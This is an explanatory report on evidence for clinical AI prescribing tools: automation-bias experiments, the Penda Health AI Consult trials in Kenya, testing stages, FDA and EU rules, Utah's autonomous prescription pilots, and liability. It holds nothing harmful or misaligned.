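In a computer-based experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of fluids and vasopressors for 16 patients with sepsis. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a simple explanation of which measurements had counted most. The table gives the average distance between the doses doctors chose with this extra information and the doses doctors chose with the patient's data alone.

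| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's suggested doses changed what doctors prescribed, whether or not they came with an explanation. The effect of seeing other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. Doctors' attitudes to AI and years of experience had little or no connection with how closely they followed its suggestions.

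The advice made doctors' doses more similar when the recommended dose was below the usual one, but more varied when it was above. A hospital therefore can't assume that giving everyone the same tool will standardise care.

Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the study can't show whether the changes would have helped them.

### Trained doctors, senior doctors and a useless drug

Later experiments tested whether doctors do better when they have the evidence to correct the AI. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked moderately and equally well for both groups in one experiment, and did not work at all in the other. In both experiments the physicians trusted the AI, although information about the patients could have shown that the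 classifications were wrong. In the second, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless. More than 200 physicians in Spain took part, according to the OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026). Doctors may do better with real drugs, because they can use what they know about them to question the advice.

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice, a difference of 14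 percentage points after adjustment. The trial had no group without AI or without training, so it doesn't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none or how much the course helped.

Experience gives clinicians more protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

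| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded most mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. If prescribers were equally easy to mislead, and a drug model gave 50 wrong suggestions in 1,000, a very experienced prescriber would miss about 27 of them.

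These experiments concentrate errors in a few cases and may exaggerate how much clinicians defer to AI at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about copying, but the two groups' treatment plans did not differ significantly either, so the chatbot had no detectable influence on treatment.

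### Penda Health in Kenya

The largest tests on treatment decisions with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and see patients of every age. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's general language model GPT-4o with instructions that summarise local guidelines. Because the model was not trained on local prescribing, the results are weak evidence of how clinicians would respond to a medication recommender like EviDrug.

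AI Consult uses a language model to check a diagnosis or drug in the background after the clinician enters it, whereas a recommender makes its suggestion first. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore, and a red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it. The clinician then decides whether to change the plan.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to a tool called AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated the notes from a sample of visits. After a month of adjustment, clinicians with AI Consult made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which works out to errors in about 49% of visits instead of 57%.

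These high error rates partly reflect a demanding rating scale, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether the treatment was wrong. The raters saw only the notes, and because the tool prompts clinicians to complete them, some of the gain may come from better documentation. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, recruited the raters and helped to write the paper.

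Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a stricter trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (June 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, an inappropriate prescription and death.

| Result | AI Consult | Control |
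|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 | 17 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

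Experts were more likely to approve the treatment plans in the AI group's notes, but the tool did not change how often clinicians used antibiotics correctly. The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended in the same network, so some control clinicians may have already learned from the tool, which would make the groups more alike.

Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and the experts judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response to the alert justified in only 28.4% of cases. In these clinics, clinicians neglected good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

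Clinicians would also make many errors of omission if they took the absence of a warning to mean that the prescription was right. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits that ended with a green light for treatment.

### What a reviewer can check

Clinicians can check a suggestion most easily when the screen shows the information behind it. Suppose a model recommends apixaban for a patient based on three diagnosis codes, but she recently had a bleed that nobody coded. Her doctor can see that the bleed is missing if the screen lists the codes, but has to remember it without help if the screen shows only the drug.

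The evidence that explanations make this easier is poor. Jacobs and colleagues tested four versions of their antidepressant recommendations. The score without any recommendation was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the model used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
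| Prescribing rules, such as a sedating drug for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

When the advice was wrong, none of the explanations brought the score back to 0.357. The score was lowest with the four facts, the format closest to showing the model's inputs, and only this format had a statistically clear fall compared with no advice. Facts that are true of the patient may make a bad recommendation look well founded. However, the differences between the formats are small, and the study doesn't establish which one is best.

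Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports a study in which about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants diagnosed patients with help from deliberately biased AI. Showing them how the AI had reached its predictions did not undo the harm caused by the bias. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice. Some also said that the measurements in the explanations made no physiological sense. Hospitals therefore can't judge an explanation by asking clinicians whether they find it useful.

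Checking suggestions also takes time. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor with 20 patients, each with 15 suggested drugs, would need 100 minutes to spend 20 seconds on each suggestion, and 20 seconds is too short to look up a kidney test and an old allergy. In Penda's clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes.

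The timing of advice also matters. Penda first considered running its check when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes typing in a field, and cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds.

### Skill after long use

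Reviewers need the skill to prescribe without the model, and they may lose it if they rarely do so. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern, citing a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also concerns a visual skill, which may fade at a different rate from knowledge of drugs.

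Penda's experience suggests that clinicians can also learn from a tool to avoid mistakes before it flags them. The share of visits in which the first check of some part of the clinician's work came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. But the clinicians with AI Consult still had it when the researchers measured this, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

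The difference may arise because AI Consult responds to a plan the clinician has already made, while a recommender can supply the plan. Supplying the plan would give clinicians less practice at making their own, but no trial has compared the two designs over several years of prescribing.

### Which kinds of oversight have evidence behind them?

Penda's checks have the best evidence, and they relied on active management as well as software. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Managers then appointed a skilled user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month, which could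 have been due to chance, to 12.7%.

Penda made the software faster during the same months, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved little by the end. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts. These efforts have not yet clearly improved patients' health.

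Asking doctors to decide before they see a model's advice does not stop the advice from influencing them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors in a simulated ward prescribed fluids and vasopressors and then saw the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%). Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, we can't tell whether deciding first reduced the advice's influence.

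Most medication recommenders rely on a weaker arrangement, in which the software lists drugs and the clinician makes the final decision. This arrangement, like many legal duties of human oversight, assumes that the reviewer pays attention. In the OrderRex trial, physicians found such lists convenient, but the trial did not test whether they would reject a harmful drug.

In a JAMA essay described by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, the technology investor Vinod Khosla and two others argue that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two together, so human correction is likely to make care worse. The antidepressant experiment is weak evidence for this argument. The recommendations scored 0.667 and the clinicians who saw them scored 0.356, but Jacobs and colleagues had fixed the 0.667 in advance by choosing how many recommendations would be right.

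The argument also depends on AI being better than clinicians, and scoring a model against clinicians' own prescriptions can't show that.

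## What testing and rules should come before use on patients?

Many clinicians in experiments followed wrong advice, so hospitals can't count on them to catch a model's mistakes. Developers and hospitals need to find most of those mistakes before anyone prescribes from the model's output. They usually test in stages, starting with old records, where testing puts nobody at risk, and ending with current patients.

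| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Later records from the same hospital | Whether the model goes out of date as prescribing changes | Whether it works elsewhere |
| Records from other hospitals | Whether it depends on local coding habits and drug lists | Whether its advice would help patients |
| Review by independent clinicians | Dangerous suggestions, and sensible ones that differ from the record | Mistakes that most clinicians share |
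| Silent trial | Missing or late inputs, breakdowns, the number of suggestions | How clinicians will respond |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, and the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and gradual decline | The cause of a change, unless some clinicians work without the model |

MIMIC is a poor dataset for the first stage because its curators shifted each patient's dates to protect privacy. MIMIC-IV places a patient only within a three-year window.

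A model that fails at a second hospital may still be useful there if the hospital retrains it on local records. But the retrained version is a new model, so the original model's scores from the first hospital don't apply to it.

Clinical reviewers should have no stake in the model and should not know which prescriptions came from it. LEAP's reviewer was a co-author of the paper, so may not have met either condition. Having two reviewers for each case also helps. If they agree with each other on 80% of prescriptions, a model that agrees with each of them 80% of the time has done as well as this test can show.

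Off-policy evaluation could also estimate how patients would have fared under the model's advice, but the estimate is usually too imprecise to settle whether to use the model on patients.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the output where their clinicians can't see it. This is the most direct test for label leakage, because the model receives only the data in the hospital's system at that moment. When Mrs Hale arrives in November, nobody has yet coded her heart failure or atrial fibrillation. A model that scored well on her finished record might now have only her March diagnoses and predict little beyond metformin and lisinopril.

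Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran a silent trial of a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants from ultrasound images. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance. They traced the fall to changes in patient age, image format and which kidney was affected. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two new sets of patients.

Nobody acts on the model's output in a silent trial, so the trial also produces records that the model has not influenced. Researchers still have to compare the predictions with what clinicians ordered, so a high score, as on old records, shows only that the model agrees with clinicians.

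The team must decide in advance what to do if the hidden output reveals a danger, such as a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy. Staying silent could harm the patient, but warning the doctor changes the care the trial is meant to observe. A clinician outside the ward team could check the most serious warnings every day and step in when necessary.

### How large a trial has to be

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better with the model than without it. The number of patients depends heavily on the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common formula for the size of each group is

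n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates expected without and with the model. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A trial of a model that would cut deaths in hospital from 5% to 4.5% needs about 28,000 patients in each group. If the model would instead cut the share of patients who get a certain antibiotic from 50% to 36%, the trial needs about 190 in each group.

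Researchers often randomise whole hospitals, because doctors who have the tool can influence colleagues who don't. These trials need more patients, since patients in one hospital resemble each other more than patients in different hospitals do.

### INSPIRE: one question about antibiotics

The INSPIRE trials tested record-based prescribing advice in this way. Doctors usually choose the first antibiotic before the laboratory identifies the bacterium. Extended-spectrum antibiotics also work against many resistant bacteria, but overusing them encourages resistance. According to APhA's *Electronic prompts could improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* (2024), most hospital patients with pneumonia can safely take standard antibiotics, but clinicians hesitate to prescribe them in case the patient has a resistant infection.

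An algorithm used each patient's record to estimate the risk of a resistant infection. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient whose risk was below 10%, the ordering software displayed the estimate and recommended a standard drug. If Mrs Hale's doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic for her pneumonia, the prompt would appear if her risk was 3% but not if it was 20%.

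In the pneumonia trial, Gohil, Hayden and colleagues randomised 59 American community hospitals, covering 96,451 patients (*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*). The prompts came with education and feedback for clinicians, and the comparison hospitals continued their routine efforts to limit antibiotic use. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 28.4%, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* (2024), with no increase in transfers to intensive care or in length of stay.

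Gohil, Septimus and Kleinman (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Urinary Tract Infection*, asked the same question about a different infection. CIDRAP News' *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports the reductions in all four trials over the first three days in hospital, which were 17% for urinary infections, 28% each for pneumonia and skin infections, and 35% for abdominal infections.

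These results are strong evidence about prescribing, but they don't show that the patients themselves did better. The main expected benefit is less resistance, which would largely help future patients. The trials also can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the education and feedback.

### Why a whole prescription is harder to test

INSPIRE's algorithm predicted whether a patient had a resistant bacterium, which a laboratory can check. But a medication recommender predicts doctors' orders, and no laboratory test can show whether an order was right.

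The trials also concerned one decision with one clear alternative. Researchers could measure the result from drug orders within days, and doctors could switch drugs when the lab results arrived. A recommender's advice for Mrs Hale might cover five drug classes, each with its own benefits, harms and time scale. An anticoagulant prevents strokes over years, while too much diuretic can cause a fall within a week.

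A trial that measures a single outcome can miss benefits and harms that cancel out. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, a recommender's extra anticoagulants prevent five hospital admissions for stroke and its extra sedatives cause five for falls. A trial that counted only total admissions would find no effect. Researchers would need to measure several outcomes to separate the benefit from the harm, and would need more patients to detect a difference in each.

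The papers that introduced LEAP, SafeDrug, COGNet and EviDrug report tests on past records but no randomised trials on patients. The closest randomised evidence comes from OrderRex, which physicians used on simulated patients, and from AI Consult in Kenya, which checks treatment plans that clinicians have already made. Neither shows that a model that writes whole prescriptions, or plans a sequence of them, would help patients.

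### What researchers should report

Three checklists cover different stages of testing and set out what a paper should report. A study can follow one completely and still be badly designed.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items for studies that develop or test a prediction model. Researchers should define the outcome, explain how and when they measured each input, justify the number of patients and describe how they handled missing data. They should report accuracy for important subgroups as well as overall, explain what they did about fairness, and state whether others can obtain the data and code. For a model that predicts drug treatments, reporting when each input became available would show whether it used discharge codes.

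DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting checklist for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients, after a silent trial and before a large randomised one. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the users and their training, how often users followed the advice, any changes to the system during the study, and any errors and harms. They should also report how easy the system is to use, which a test on old records can't measure.

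CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should state the version of the algorithm, explain how they selected its inputs and handled poor or missing ones, and describe how its output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse its errors and state whether others can access the system.

### Monitoring, and a plan for withdrawal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a model can harm patients even as its accuracy rises after release. Hospitals therefore need to track outcomes such as deaths, readmissions and severe drug reactions, ideally comparing wards that use the model with randomly chosen wards that do not.

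The plan should state in advance what result will make the hospital switch the model off. Suppose a hospital normally sees 10 severe drug reactions a month and decides to pause the model if there are more than 16. Chance alone would cause a pause in about 3% of months. If the model raised the true rate by 20%, to 12 a month, the count would pass 16 in only about 10% of months, so the hospital would also need to check totals over longer periods.

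Withdrawing the system also requires someone with the authority to stop it and enough clinicians to do the work without it. If a hospital has cut staff because software handles renewals, switching the software off may delay treatment.

### What American regulators review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support from the definition of a device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in final form in January. Software must meet four criteria:

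1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion is the hardest for a neural network to meet. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they built and tested the algorithm. If software suggests apixaban for Mrs Hale and displays her atrial fibrillation and the guideline that supports the drug, her doctor can check the basis for the suggestion. The doctor can't do that if the software displays only a probability of 0.60 from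 a model like EviDrug.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the disclosure requirements in the 2022 version of the FDA's guidance virtually impossible to meet, partly because developers want to protect their methods. The FDA relaxed another part of its position in 2026. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency will not enforce device requirements for software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. It previously expected such software to offer several options.

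Software for urgent decisions is still more likely to need FDA review. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how time-critical a decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. A system that recommends vasopressor doses every few hours, like the AI Clinician, would probably count as a device. The exclusion also applies only to software for health professionals, so it doesn't cover an app that prescribes directly to patients.

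From 28 December 2026, a US federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). American hospitals may then get less information about the tools they use, though they could still demand it in their contracts.

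### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, software that helps doctors choose treatments is generally a medical device that needs outside certification, and the AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk. Developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, train it on relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep technical documentation and logs, and tell users how accurate it is and where it fails. A system trained on representative data can still reproduce past undertreatment.

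Developers must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people should understand its limits, be aware of automation bias, and be able to override the output or stop the system. Hospitals must assign trained staff to this work and monitor the system in use.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including medical devices. Developers must still provide clinical evidence under European medical device law.

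### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI prescribe without a clinician's prior approval. Its Office of AI Policy can waive a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, and can extend the waiver up to twice.

The company Doctronic received the first such agreement for prescriptions. Its AI renews about 190 drugs for patients who already take them, but can't start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, in which physicians would review the output for the first 250 patients before it took effect and for the next 1,000 afterwards. The state later tightened the plan. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before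 it can advance, and the office removed butalbital and flecainide from the list.

In another renewal pilot, for psychiatric drugs, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

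Since October 2026, Nolla Health's AI has also issued first prescriptions, for acne. It examines photographs of the face and structured answers, and chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels for adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
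2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The state's FAQ describes the rules differently. Two independent physicians approve each early prescription, and a pilot can advance only after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops (cases the AI should have passed to a human) across hundreds of cases. Later audits are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review, which amounts to an automatic withdrawal plan.

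### What the stages can detect

Testing in stages limits how many patients an early failure can affect, but small groups are likely to miss rare harms. If no serious harm occurs among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Upper limits this high may be acceptable for acne creams but are less reassuring for blood thinners.

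Checking a random sample can also miss harmful prescriptions. Suppose 5 of 1,000 prescriptions are harmful and physicians check a random 10%. The chance that none of the five is in the sample is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Reports from patients and pharmacists would have to reveal any that the sample missed.

Automation bias could also raise the agreement rate, even when the AI's decision is poor, because the physician sees that decision before judging it. Having some physicians decide without seeing the AI's choice, then comparing the two decisions, would give a better estimate of agreement.

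None of these stages compares patients who use the AI with similar patients who don't. About three months into the renewal pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Physicians were still approving every renewal then. When they disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most.

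### Supporters and critics

Supporters mostly point to access to care. Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that AI matters most when people would otherwise get no care. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that about one in three Americans live in areas with too little health care. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz argues that easier prescription renewals will help patients keep taking their drugs and avoid emergency visits. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considers the Utah pilot's safeguards meaningful and cites shortages of clinicians in rural areas.

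Critics reply that each renewal is a new clinical decision. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Mrs Hale takes one, apixaban, and an AI that relied on her old record would miss a new ulcer unless it asked the right questions and she recognised the symptoms.

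Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that nobody had consulted it. The state refused, but a working group from the board now reviews new proposals. Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, says the system has so far been too cautious and has passed many uncontroversial cases to doctors. Referring more cases to doctors reduces the risk of harm, but also the time the system saves.

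It is also unclear whether federal law permits the pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, notes that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

### Who is liable?

In Utah's pilots, every prescription is issued under the licence of a physician who works with the company, and the company must have insurance or its own funds to cover malpractice claims. Patients keep their usual right to sue, and the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, also forbids the company to disclaim liability in its terms of service.

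Utah is considering permanent rules. Under a draft bill that the office published on 24 November 2026, a licensed clinician must evaluate each output for the individual patient before it takes effect. Checking only a sample of outputs, checking them after they take effect, or letting them take effect unless someone objects would not count as meaningful review. Neither would review by a clinician who has too many cases or too little time or information. The acne pilot's second and third stages would therefore remain legal only under a temporary agreement with the state.

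The draft divides liability according to who could have prevented the error. A clinician who follows wrong advice would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the mistake. If the screen listed Mrs Hale's recent bleed beside a recommendation for apixaban, her doctor would probably lose that protection. Hospitals and developers would not get this presumption. When a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, those who control it could be sued as health care providers, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

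New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, a patient harmed by a defective system will also be able to claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence.

Liability can also influence whether doctors resist wrong advice. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% did. When participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share was 48.8%. Doctors who expect a jury to blame them for overruling a model have a reason to follow it even when they doubt it. Published error rates would give them some protection.
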